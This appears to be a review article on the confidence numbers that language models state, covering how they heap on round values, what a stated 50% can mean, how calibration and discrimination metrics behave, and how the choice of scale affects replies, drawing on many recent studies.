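# Round and middling numbers in the confidence that AI models state

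## Stated confidence and five readings of "50%"

Stated confidence, which researchers also call verbalized confidence, is a probability that a language model writes in its reply, such as the "85%" after an answer to a quiz question. A user can get the number just by asking for it in plain words, without access to the model's inner workings, so the method suits closed commercial systems. Software built on a model may use the number to decide whether to show an answer, check it again or pass the question to a person.

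A model may be free to write any whole number from 0 to 100, but Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that three values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's replies. This is called heaping, and a conspicuous number such as 0, 50, 90 or 100 is a focal answer when it appears more often than its neighbours. People heap too, and in surveys that ask for probabilities the troublesome number is 50. Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, treat some replies of "50 percent" as real or rounded probabilities and others as a way of not answering. Whether a model's 50% divides in the same way depends on what the number measures.

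### A prompt and its reply

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) includes a complete example. The question is how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. The model must answer without explanation and give a confidence between 0 and 100, defined as how likely it thinks its answer is to be true. The reply is "3, 85%". Dai and Wang's similar prompt also labels the ends of the scale (0 is "no confidence at all", 100 is "absolute certainty") and requires an integer. The single tidy number is partly a result of such instructions, since when Dai and Wang left the integer rule out of a pilot, about 8% of replies contained something else, such as the range "85–90".

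One way to estimate a model's confidence without asking for it is to use its token probabilities. Tokens are the words, parts of words or digits that a model writes in, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Anyone who can see these probabilities can tell how strongly the model favoured the answer it gave. For an answer of several tokens, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes the geometric mean of their probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

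Such a score reflects the wording as well as the claim. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, point out that when a claim has many possible paraphrases, each may have a low probability, however sure the model is of the claim. The score also depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the token score of the same answers in two contexts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

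The tokens in a stated confidence number also have probabilities of their own. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lets the model begin its confidence with "0." and then reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could come next. Each digit stands for the middle of its interval, so a model that puts 0.6 on the digit 8 and 0.4 on the digit 9 gets 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89, while a single written reply would not show how the probability was split.

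Agreement among repeated answers is the share of replies that give a particular answer when the model is asked the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Measuring it doesn't require token probabilities. If four out of five replies give 3 bolts, the agreement is 0.8. Five replies allow only six possible values, so this measure is coarse too, but because of the small number of replies rather than because the model favours certain numbers.

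These measures overlap but are not interchangeable. On 50 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence, though the difference is well within the error for such a small sample. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity carries information about its stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities provide. This is some reason to speak of a model as having a "belief" or internal estimate, which its written number may or may not match.

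### Two questions on one scale

"How likely is this event?" and "how likely is your answer to be right?" are easy to confuse, since both take a reply from 0 to 100. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 20%. It should answer 20% when asked how likely rain is, but "no" and 80% when asked whether it will rain and how sure it is of its answer.

For a yes/no question, then, confidence in the likelier answer is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, so it cannot sensibly fall below 50%. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) uses a prompt of this kind. The model must pick the answer it thinks likelier, even if unsure, and then estimate the probability that the answer is correct, so 50% here means a pure guess.

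On a four-option question, a stated 50% implies some knowledge because it is twice the chance rate. Confidence across four mutually exclusive options should total 100%, a standard that *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) applies to models, so a blind guess deserves 25%. A model might reach 50% by ruling out two options and having no reason to prefer either of the others. On an open question like the one about the robe, a blind guess would almost never be right, so 50% implies even more knowledge.

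A stated 50% can also be ambiguous when the prompt is about an event. The scale in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) labels 50 "equally likely either way", which fixes the meaning of the number but leaves no option for "I don't know". A forecasting prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) always requires a probability and tells a model that cannot answer to use the base rate, which is how often such events happen in general. A second version of the prompt also asks how confident the model is in that probability. A forecast of 0.5 is a claim about the world if that confidence is high, but closer to "I don't know" if it is low. Most prompts don't ask for this second rating.

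### Five readings

Kleinjans and van Soest's model describes how human respondents report probabilities. A person first chooses between declining to answer, giving a 50 that has nothing to do with the probability in question, and giving a probability. Anyone who gives a probability then rounds it to the nearest multiple of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50. Rounding to a multiple of 50 turns every belief between 25% and 75% into 50%. Adding vague beliefs to this scheme and splitting the uninformative 50 by its cause gives five readings of an AI model's 50%, though for AI models this list is a proposal rather than a finding.

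| Reading | What lies behind the number | A stated 50% | A stated 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precise belief | An estimate of exactly that size | A fair coin will land heads | A ball from an urn of nine red and one white will be red |
| Rounded belief | A finer estimate near the round number | An estimate of 0.47 that a bill will pass | An estimate of 0.88 that a bridge opened in 1932 |
| Imprecise belief | A range that no one number describes well | Somewhere from 0.3 to 0.7 that an obscure start-up lasts the year | Somewhere from 0.8 to 0.97 that a half-remembered date is right |
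| Evasion | A more definite estimate than the reply admits | An estimate of 0.8 that a named politician will lose, reported as even odds | An estimate of 0.99 that a user's proof is wrong, softened to leave some room |
| Default number | A habit, whatever the estimate | "50%" for every forecast on every subject | "90%" after every answer, good or bad |

A default number is always a non-answer because it carries no information about the probability that the prompt asked for. An evasion may still carry some information. If a model moved each estimate halfway to 0.5, it would turn 0.8 into 0.65 and 0.9 into 0.70, and a reader who knew this could recover the original estimates. Moving a number toward the middle, away from what the evidence supports, is hedging. More than one reading can apply to the same answer. For example, a model with a vague belief between 0.4 and 0.65 may choose 50% because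 it is the roundest number in that range.

Theorists dispute the distinction between a precise and an imprecise 50%. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of methods for statistical inference, compares someone who knows nothing about a die with someone who is sure that it is fair. Both might assign one sixth to each face despite the enormous difference in what they know, which the review finds unacceptable. It proposes using a lower and an upper probability instead, which are far apart for the person who knows nothing and close together for the one who is sure.

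A Bayesian, who represents every belief by ordinary probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, can reply that one number is enough for the next toss and that the difference shows up later. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, give the standard case. An observer who starts with no view about a coin's bias, and has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses, predicts heads with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One head in two tosses gives 0.5, and so do twenty heads in forty. After one more head, the prediction based on two tosses rises to 0.60, while the one based on forty rises only to about 0.51.

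On this view, a 50% based on little evidence is still precise but easy to shift. The written "50%" looks the same either way, so a researcher has to ask for a range or supply new evidence to learn more. New evidence is an imperfect test for models, though, because Li and colleagues found that the weight of a model's belief depended on the form of the evidence. Across nine models, 64 coin tosses carried the same weight as 20 to 53 new ones when the model had read the full sequence, and 9 to 151 when it had read only the totals.

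It is also hard to show that a number is a default. Dai and Wang call each model's most common number a default output because the model was right less often than the number implied. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was right on 79% of the questions for which it wrote 100. But a model that sincerely overestimated its accuracy would show the same gap.

### Scoring the numbers

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the thing turns out true: of the answers to which a model gives 80%, 80% should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

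$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \rvert$$

*n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 60 of its answers, of which 48 are right, and 50% confidence in the other 40, of which 22 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

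Discrimination is how reliably correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of the exact numbers used. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model above gave 70 correct and 30 wrong answers, which make 2,100 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 864 of them, and heaping produces ties in another 972, so the AUROC is (864 + 486)/2,100, or about 0.64. If the model had written 80% and 55% instead of 90% and 50%, its ECE would have been zero but its AUROC would have been the same.

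A model can score well on calibration even when its stated confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) note in *Just Ask for Calibration* that a system that guesses at random on two-way questions and always reports 50% has a perfect ECE. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer, which gave a very good ECE of 0.064 but no discrimination. Heaping also makes ECE unstable because most bins are empty. For one set of GPT-5.2 replies, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins that held equal numbers of answers.

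The Brier score responds to both qualities. It is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false, averaged over questions; lower is better. A report of 50% always costs 0.25, whatever happens, because the outcome is half a unit away on either side. For someone whose true belief is *q* and who reports *r*, the expected cost is

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = q(1-q) + (r-q)^2$$

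The last term is zero only when *r* equals *q*, so reporting the true belief gives the lowest average penalty. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. If the true belief is 0.85, the average penalty is 0.1275 for reporting 0.85, 0.13 for rounding up to 0.90, and 0.19 for hedging down to 0.60. Under this score, rounding therefore raises the penalty far less than hedging does.

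Hedging reduces the worst-case penalty. If the event fails to happen, a report of 0.85 receives a penalty of 0.7225, whereas a report of 0.60 receives 0.36. However, the score does not show why a number was middling. A report of 50% receives the same 0.25 penalty whether the model is predicting a fair coin toss or stating 50% out of habit.

### Where the practice came from

Lin and colleagues introduced the term "verbalized probability" in 2022. They trained GPT-3 further on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, each paired with the model's own answer and a confidence equal to its success rate on that kind of question. On new questions with several right answers, the written numbers had a better Brier score (0.220) than the token probabilities of the answers (0.374). The token probabilities did better on new multiplication and division problems. In a footnote, Lin and colleagues suggest that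 the trained model would write a number such as 96% only if that exact number had appeared in its training.

A year later Tian and colleagues asked chat models, without extra training, for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. On trivia questions ChatGPT's stated numbers had an ECE of 0.068, about half the 0.140 obtained from agreement among ten repeated answers. Within weeks, Xiong and colleagues tested five models on a wider range of tasks and got less encouraging results. The stated numbers were mostly between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, and telling the model to be "cautious" barely changed their spread. Xiong and colleagues suggested that models might be imitating the way people talk about confidence, but did not test this.

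## How often models repeat the same few numbers

Dai and Wang gave six models 3,136 questions from three standard collections: 1,000 four-option knowledge questions (MMLU), 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 817 multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table shows how the models used the 0–100 confidence scale, averaged across the three collections.

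| Model | Favourite number | Replies at that number | Replies at the top three numbers | Distinct numbers used | Entropy (bits) | Accuracy at the favourite number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 1.42 | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 1.88 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 1.71 | 76% |
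| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 1.12 | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B (Alibaba) | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 1.01 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 0.95 | 79% |

The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, and 89% to 97% of each model's replies were multiples of five. In these runs the models always wrote the most likely next token, which could exaggerate the heaping, since a model that gave 95 only a slightly higher probability than 92 would write 95 every time. But when Dai and Wang sampled GPT-5.2's tokens at random according to their probabilities, 88% of its replies to the MMLU questions were still multiples of five.

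Entropy measures how hard it is to guess which number comes next. A model would have an entropy of 6.66 bits if it used all 101 numbers equally often, and 1 bit if it used only two equally often. Dai and Wang report entropies from 0.95 to 1.88 bits, but some look too low for the shares in the same table. Gemini wrote 100 in 68.4% of its replies, one of two other numbers in 23.7%, and something else in 7.9%. Even if each of those three groups were a single number, the entropy would be about 1.15 bits, above the reported 0.95. The shares are safer to rely on, and they are enough to show heavy heaping.

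The pattern also appears in classification tasks. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label 872 film reviews as positive or negative. It used eight different confidence values, and gave exactly 95 in more than half of its replies. Across four classification tasks, the five most common values covered 92% of replies from Qwen3-32B and 96% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Letting the models reason before they answered lowered those shares only to 89% and 90%.

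Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, asked two older models, Aya23 and Llama 3 70B, to rate each word of machine translations with a number between 0 and 1. The models could have used any number of decimals, but every rating was a multiple of 0.1, and 97% of Aya23's ratings were multiples of 0.2.

### Are the models simply usually right?

A model that is right 95% of the time, but cannot distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones, should state 95% confidence in every answer. Its stated confidence would then cluster near the top of the scale and still be well calibrated.

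Dai and Wang's results count against this explanation, since every model in the table was right less often than its most common confidence number implied. The models also didn't use these numbers less often when the questions were harder for them. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 85% on MMLU and 74% on TruthfulQA, but it wrote 95 for 41% of MMLU questions and 42% of TruthfulQA questions. Gemini's accuracy fell from 82% on MMLU to 70% on TruthfulQA, while its share of 100s rose from 66% to 70%.

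The mathematics results need more caution. Dai and Wang report that GPT-5.2 solved 78% of the school problems, whereas GPT-4 had solved 93.6% of such problems in Xiong and colleagues' tests three years earlier. The newer model is unlikely to be so much worse, so the grading may have missed some correct answers. If so, a stated confidence of 95 could have been about right for GPT-5.2 on these problems. The gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU doesn't depend on them, but it is smaller. GPT-5.2 was right on 89% of the questions for which it wrote 95, and Gemini on 83% of those for which it wrote 100.

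High stated confidence is sometimes justified. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested several models on reading values from pictures of charts. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 97.9, and it got 97.1% of the answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence was 97.8, but it got only 84.3% right. The confidence numbers alone would have given a user no reason to trust one model more than the other.

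Another way to test the explanation is to ask models how confident they are in answers that can't all be right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports the total confidence that models gave to the four options of a multiple-choice question. The average total was above 100% with every method the study used to measure confidence. A good record on such questions can't justify a total above 100%, because only one of the four options is correct.

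*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on scenarios designed to leave it uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, in 27% when it had the option to abstain, and in 80% when it had to choose a number on a scale where 5 meant "certain". Such a large difference between reply formats suggests that the model did not write high numbers only because it was usually right.

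Models' choices can also be inconsistent with their stated confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, collected 15,000 stated confidences from five small Qwen2.5 models, and 13,121 of them were 90 or higher. In a separate prompt, the same models could answer or pass, gaining one point for a right answer, losing two for a wrong one and scoring zero for a pass. Answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, but the models still passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

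### Small models that almost always write 95 or more

The most extreme heaping comes from small models. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) put 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). A short instruction asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, 91.7% of a model's confidence ratings were 95 or higher, and this share ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across the models. Cacioli had predicted only that the average would exceed 60%. Most of the models answered between 59% and 76% of the questions correctly, far too few to justify such high confidence.

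Cacioli then asked whether the numbers were worth analysing at all. Clinical personality tests include checks for answer sheets that nobody can interpret, for example because the respondent ticked "true" throughout, and Cacioli adapted this idea for models. The screen works as follows:

1. Count every confidence of 50 or more as "high" and the rest as "low".
2. Reject the numbers at once if the model used fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of its replies fall on one side of the line.
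3. Otherwise, sort the answers into four groups (right or wrong, high or low confidence) and check that each group holds at least five answers.
4. Reject the numbers if at least 95% of wrong answers have high confidence, if at least half of right answers have low confidence, or if low confidence is more common among right answers than among wrong ones. Each of these rules also has a margin for chance.

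All seven models failed at the second step. Two of them never wrote a number below 50 in more than 500 replies.

This test is crude because its only cutoff is 50. A model that wrote 60 after every doubtful answer and 95 after every solid one would also fail, even though its confidence would be very useful, because both numbers count as high. The share of replies at 95 or above is therefore better evidence against these models than their failing the test.

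The usual remedy for overconfidence is recalibration, which replaces each number a model writes with how often the model is right when it writes that number. If a model writes 95 after each of 100 answers and 70 are right, recalibration turns every 95 into 70, and the calibration error drops to zero. But the right and wrong answers still share the same number, as they would under any rule that uses only the written number, so a user still can't tell from it which answers to check.

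Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in five verbal categories, converted the categories to probabilities and recalibrated them. On 842 questions, the resulting confidence was better calibrated than agreement among ten repeated answers, with an ECE of 0.033 against 0.068. However, its resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different confidence, was half as high (0.032 against 0.064).

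Cacioli did find some information in the small models' numbers. Question difficulty had a correlation of 0.50 with the average confidence across the seven models. This average combines the few replies in which any model departed from its usual number, so it can show a pattern that is of little use in a single model. Individually, the models had AUROCs of only 0.527 to 0.683. The study used one short prompt and always took the most likely token, and Cacioli notes that Kumaran and colleagues saw a more graded spread of numbers in a 27-billion-parameter model.

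### How common is 50?

Researchers have seldom counted how often models write exactly 50. Dai and Wang give no figure, though they say GPT-5.2's replies concentrate on 90, 95 and 100. The available evidence suggests that 50 is rare when a model rates an answer, that it may be more common in forecasts, and that its frequency depends a good deal on the prompt.

Marashian and colleagues report the share of models' ratings of translated words that are multiples of 0.5 (0, 0.5 and 1) and the share that are multiples of 1 (0 and 1). The difference is the share at exactly 0.5. For Aya23's word ratings, this is 16.2% minus 15.9%, or 0.3%. For its ratings of single tokens, and for both kinds of rating from Llama 3 70B, the difference is zero to the precision given. The prompts didn't tell the models that they were rating their own translations, so modesty or pride can't easily explain the result.

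Models also rarely stated 50 in other studies of answers. On the film reviews, where a pure guess should be rated 50, the lowest of Qwen3-32B's eight values was 60. In Cacioli's trivia study, numbers below 95 together made up about 8% of an average model's replies, so 50 can't have made up more than that.

Models also repeat a few numbers on shorter scales. In *PRAIB* (2026), models reviewed conference papers and rated their confidence in each review from 1 to 5. DeepSeek chose 4 at least 99% of the time. GPT-5 chose the middle value, 3, in about 3% of its reviews with one prompt and 27% with another that included reviewing guidelines. The models almost never chose 1 or 2, while human reviewers used the whole scale.

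A model won't necessarily write 50 to indicate a guess. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions, 50 of which were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On those questions the models tended to write 25. The prompt had explained that 25 means a random guess and 50 a coin flip, so the result shows that the number models use for "I don't know" can follow the instructions, but not which number they would have chosen without that explanation. The overall spread of stated confidence varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale, while nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's replies were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100.

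The evidence for forecasts is indirect. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), two Claude Sonnet models with a narrative prompt gave about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. These figures come from a calibration plot, which doesn't show whether the models wrote exactly 50 or a mixture of nearby numbers. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that asks models not to favour round numbers unnecessarily. The prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026) warns against "a reflexive uniform split" across the options of a multiple-choice forecast and tells the model that "Uncertain" is not an answer. These instructions suggest that prompt writers expect such habits, which is a reason to count middling forecasts, but they don't show how often models give them.

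The newest models may use the scale differently from those in Dai and Wang's study. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested twelve models, including several current in late 2026, on questions about how land had changed over four decades of satellite records. The models gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Confidence of 0.9 or more | From 0.7 up to 0.9 | Below 0.7 | Accuracy at 0.9 or more | AUROC |
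| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 60.7% | 37.4% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.7% | 33.2% | 66.1% | 100% | 0.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.6% | 41.1% | 4.3% | 97.6% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 84.9% | 0.67 |

The two Claude models almost never went above 0.9, and their lower numbers understated their accuracy. Opus 5.5 was right in 79% of the cases where it gave less than 0.7. Haiku 5.5's average confidence was 0.45 on questions that required a map of the changes, so it must often have used the lower half of the scale. Not all current models, then, tend to write 90% or more. But *EarthRecord* reports only these broad bands, which can't show whether Haiku 5.5 repeatedly wrote 0.5 or spread its replies from 0.3 to 0.6. That would take a count of each number for each type of question.

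### What heaping does to measurement

When a model repeats the same few numbers, most bins are empty and its ECE depends on how the remaining bins divide those numbers. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 50 answers, of which 49 are right, and 100% in another 50, of which 46 are right. If both numbers fall in the same bin, average confidence is 97.5% and accuracy is 95%, so the ECE is 0.025. If narrower bins separate them, the same answers give gaps of 3 and 8 percentage points and an ECE of 0.055. Round numbers add to the problem because they often lie exactly on the edge between two bins, so which bin they fall in depends on a convention in the software.

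In Dai and Wang's data, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU rose from 0.082 with ten bins to 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 0.115 to 0.145. A small difference in ECE between two models that repeat the same few numbers may therefore come from the choice of bins.

Heaping also limits which confidence thresholds a user can choose. Merdjanovska and colleagues considered a system that keeps only the answers above some threshold. When Qwen3-32B rated the film reviews, rejecting its least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% meant rejecting 39.7%, because the model's eight confidence values allowed no threshold in between.

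The same gaps can reverse a comparison between methods. A common summary measure is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Joining the few available points with straight lines adds thresholds that nobody could set. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five ways of measuring Qwen3-32B's confidence. Agreement among four repeated answers ranked first (0.808) when they used straight lines and last (0.683) when they used steps, which include only the real thresholds. Stated confidence fell less, from 0.758 to 0.713.

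A model that repeats a few numbers can still roughly rank its right answers above its wrong ones if it gives the lower numbers mainly to wrong answers. AUROC measures this ranking and depends only on the order of the numbers. In *EarthRecord*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had the same AUROC, 0.79, even though one rarely wrote 0.9 or more and the other did so in over half of its replies.

It is less clear how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones at the top of the scale. Dai and Wang report AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88, including 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the Gemini figure doesn't fit their other results. On MMLU, Gemini was right on 83% of the questions for which it wrote 100 and on 82% of all the questions, so wrong answers received 100 almost as often as right ones. Right answers could at best tie with those wrong ones, because 100 is the highest possible number.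 Even if Gemini had ordered all its other answers perfectly, its AUROC could not have been higher than about 0.58 on MMLU, or about 0.64 on either of the other two collections.

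## Round numbers and the step that writes the answer

The number a model writes may be coarser than the estimate behind it. A model might estimate 88 for one question and 92 for another, but write 90 for both. Whether this happens depends on how the model produces the number.

### From an internal state to a printed number

A language model runs the text so far through many layers of arithmetic, which produce a long list of values, its internal state. From this state it computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state better confidence, gives the next step for a scale on which every whole number from 0 to *N* is a single token. If *f_i* is the logit of the number *i*, the probability of writing *i* rather than any other number on the scale is

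$$q_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{N} e^{f_j}}$$

The software that runs the model then picks one number, either the most likely or one drawn at random according to these probabilities. The table shows three invented cases in which only 85, 90 and 95 have any probability.

| Case | 85 | 90 | 95 | Average | Likeliest number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 88.3 | 90 |
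| B | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 91.7 | 90 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 88.2 | 85 |

The average rises by 3.4 points from A to B, but a model that always writes the likeliest number writes 90 both times. The average barely changes from A to C, but the number the model writes falls from 90 to 85.

Some models write numbers digit by digit, which can change the result. In case C, the first digit is 9 with probability 0.54 (for 90 or 95) and 8 with probability 0.46. If the model picks the most likely token at each step, it writes 9 and then 0, even though 85 is the most likely number.

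The average may differ from the internal estimate that Kumaran and colleagues found evidence for, because it reflects only how the model spreads probability over the numbers it could write.

A setting called temperature controls how the software chooses each token. The software divides every logit by the temperature before computing the probabilities, so a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged and lower values favour the most likely token more strongly. At 0, the model always writes the most likely token. When Dai and Wang raised the temperature from 0 to 1 on the MMLU questions, Llama 4 Maverick's share of multiples of five fell only from 89% to 81%, and GPT-5.2's drop was similarly small. Most of the rounding is therefore already in the token probabilities before the software chooses.

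### Scales with awkward ends

Dai and Wang also repeated their questions with scales such as 0–73 and 3–38. The ends of each scale kept their usual labels, so the highest number always meant absolute certainty. A model that was 90% confident and converted its estimate to the 0–73 scale would write 66. If replies were spread evenly over each scale, about 20% would be multiples of five. The table gives the actual shares, averaged over the three question collections.

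| Model | 0–100 | 0–97 | 0–73 | 7–79 | 14–86 | 3–38 | Out of range on 3–38 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 89.1% | 76.8% | 74.5% | 72.1% | 58.3% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 93.8% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 79.6% | 65.2% | 18.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 85.3% | 71.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 59.4% | 12.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90.1% | 87.5% | 74.8% | 73.2% | 71.9% | 62.1% | 15.4% |
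| Qwen3-235B | 92.1% | 89.5% | 78.4% | 76.8% | 75.2% | 62.5% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.3% | 92.8% | 82.6% | 81.2% | 80.1% | 68.4% | 21.2% |

Giving the scale awkward endpoints weakens the preference for multiples of five but doesn't remove it. Even on the narrowest scale, GPT-5.2 gives multiples of five about three times as often as it would if its answers were spread uniformly.

The results also suggest that Gemini doesn't write 100 only to express certainty. On the ordinary scale, Gemini wrote 100 in 68% of its replies. On the 0–73 scale, 82.4% of its replies were multiples of five, so at most 17.6% could have been 73, which meant absolute certainty on that scale. On the 0–97 scale, at most 6.2% could have been 97.

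Dai and Wang count a reply as out of range if it falls outside the scale by more than 5% of the scale's width. On 3–38 this includes any reply of 40 or more, but on 0–97 it would not include 100. They don't report which out-of-range numbers the models wrote. Numbers such as 90 would suggest that a model had fallen back on the familiar percentage scale.

These replies also make the shares in the table harder to interpret, because the shares appear to count only multiples of five inside the range. For Qwen3-30B on 3–38, 68.4% of replies are multiples of five and 21.2% are out of range, which leaves only about 10% for everything else. Much of the model's apparent move away from round numbers may therefore be a failure to follow the instructions.

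In another set of tests, Dai and Wang kept 100 as the top of the scale and raised the bottom to 20, 40 or 60. Raising it to 20 made little difference. With 60 as the bottom, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies spanned about 3 points, compared with about 12 on the ordinary scale, and its calibration error doubled from 0.08 to 0.16.

A fixed habit of writing 95 can't easily explain that increase. Dai and Wang convert every reply to a fraction of its scale before scoring it, so 95 counts as 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but as 0.875 on the 60–100 scale. GPT-5.2 was right on about 81% of the questions, so continuing to write 95 would have improved its calibration. Its replies had probably moved closer to 100, since Dai and Wang found them bunched near the top.

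### A scale of 0 to 20

Of the five scales that started at 0 and ended at a round number (5, 10, 20, 50 or 100), 0–20 gave the best results. Compared with 0–100, it lowered the calibration error of all six models by 0.02 to 0.04.

It also raised Dai and Wang's main measure, metacognitive efficiency, from 0.76 to 0.82 on average across seven models. This ratio is meant to show how much of what a model could know about its own accuracy is reflected in its stated confidence, where 1 means all of it. GPT-5.2 gained only 0.03, but the gain was the same at three temperatures and with three versions of the prompt.

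The ratio is hard to interpret. Its denominator should measure task performance, but Dai and Wang's published formula computes both the numerator and the denominator from the confidence numbers. It also counts confidence as "high" only above a cutoff, such as 0.9 of the scale. On 0–10 only a 10 is above that cutoff, but on 0–100 a 95 is too, so the cutoff may explain part of the weaker results for the coarsest scales. The comparison of 0–20 with 0–100 is safer because 19 and 20 are above the cutoff, as are 95 and 100.

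A 0–20 scale has 21 levels, which match the multiples of five on a 0–100 scale, so comparing the two tests whether the written form of a number matters. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 for 41% of the MMLU questions. If it had converted its replies to the 0–20 scale, at least 41% would have been 19. Yet 61.3% of its replies on that scale were multiples of five (0, 5, 10, 15 or 20), leaving at most 38.7% for 19 and all other numbers together. The true gap must be larger, because that 38.7% should also include 18s, converted from 90s. The numerals themselves therefore seem to affect the reply.

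Other studies did not find one best scale. Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced a 0–100 scale with a 0–9 scale and found almost no change in how well confidence helped to reject wrong answers, although the five most common values covered 99% of replies. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, had four small open models rate grammar corrections on scales of 1–5, 0–9 and 1–100. The scale whose ratings agreed best with human ratings differed from model to model.

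### Words and choices instead of numbers

If rounding were the only problem, other ways of asking for a model's confidence should rank its answers in roughly the same order. Ghosh and colleagues compared three formats in their five small Qwen2.5 models: stated numbers, five verbal labels from "certain" to "no idea", and the choice to answer or pass. They decided in advance that a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats would show that they measured the same thing.

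None came close. The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices. The negative correlation means the models were slightly more likely to pass on questions for which they had given higher numbers.

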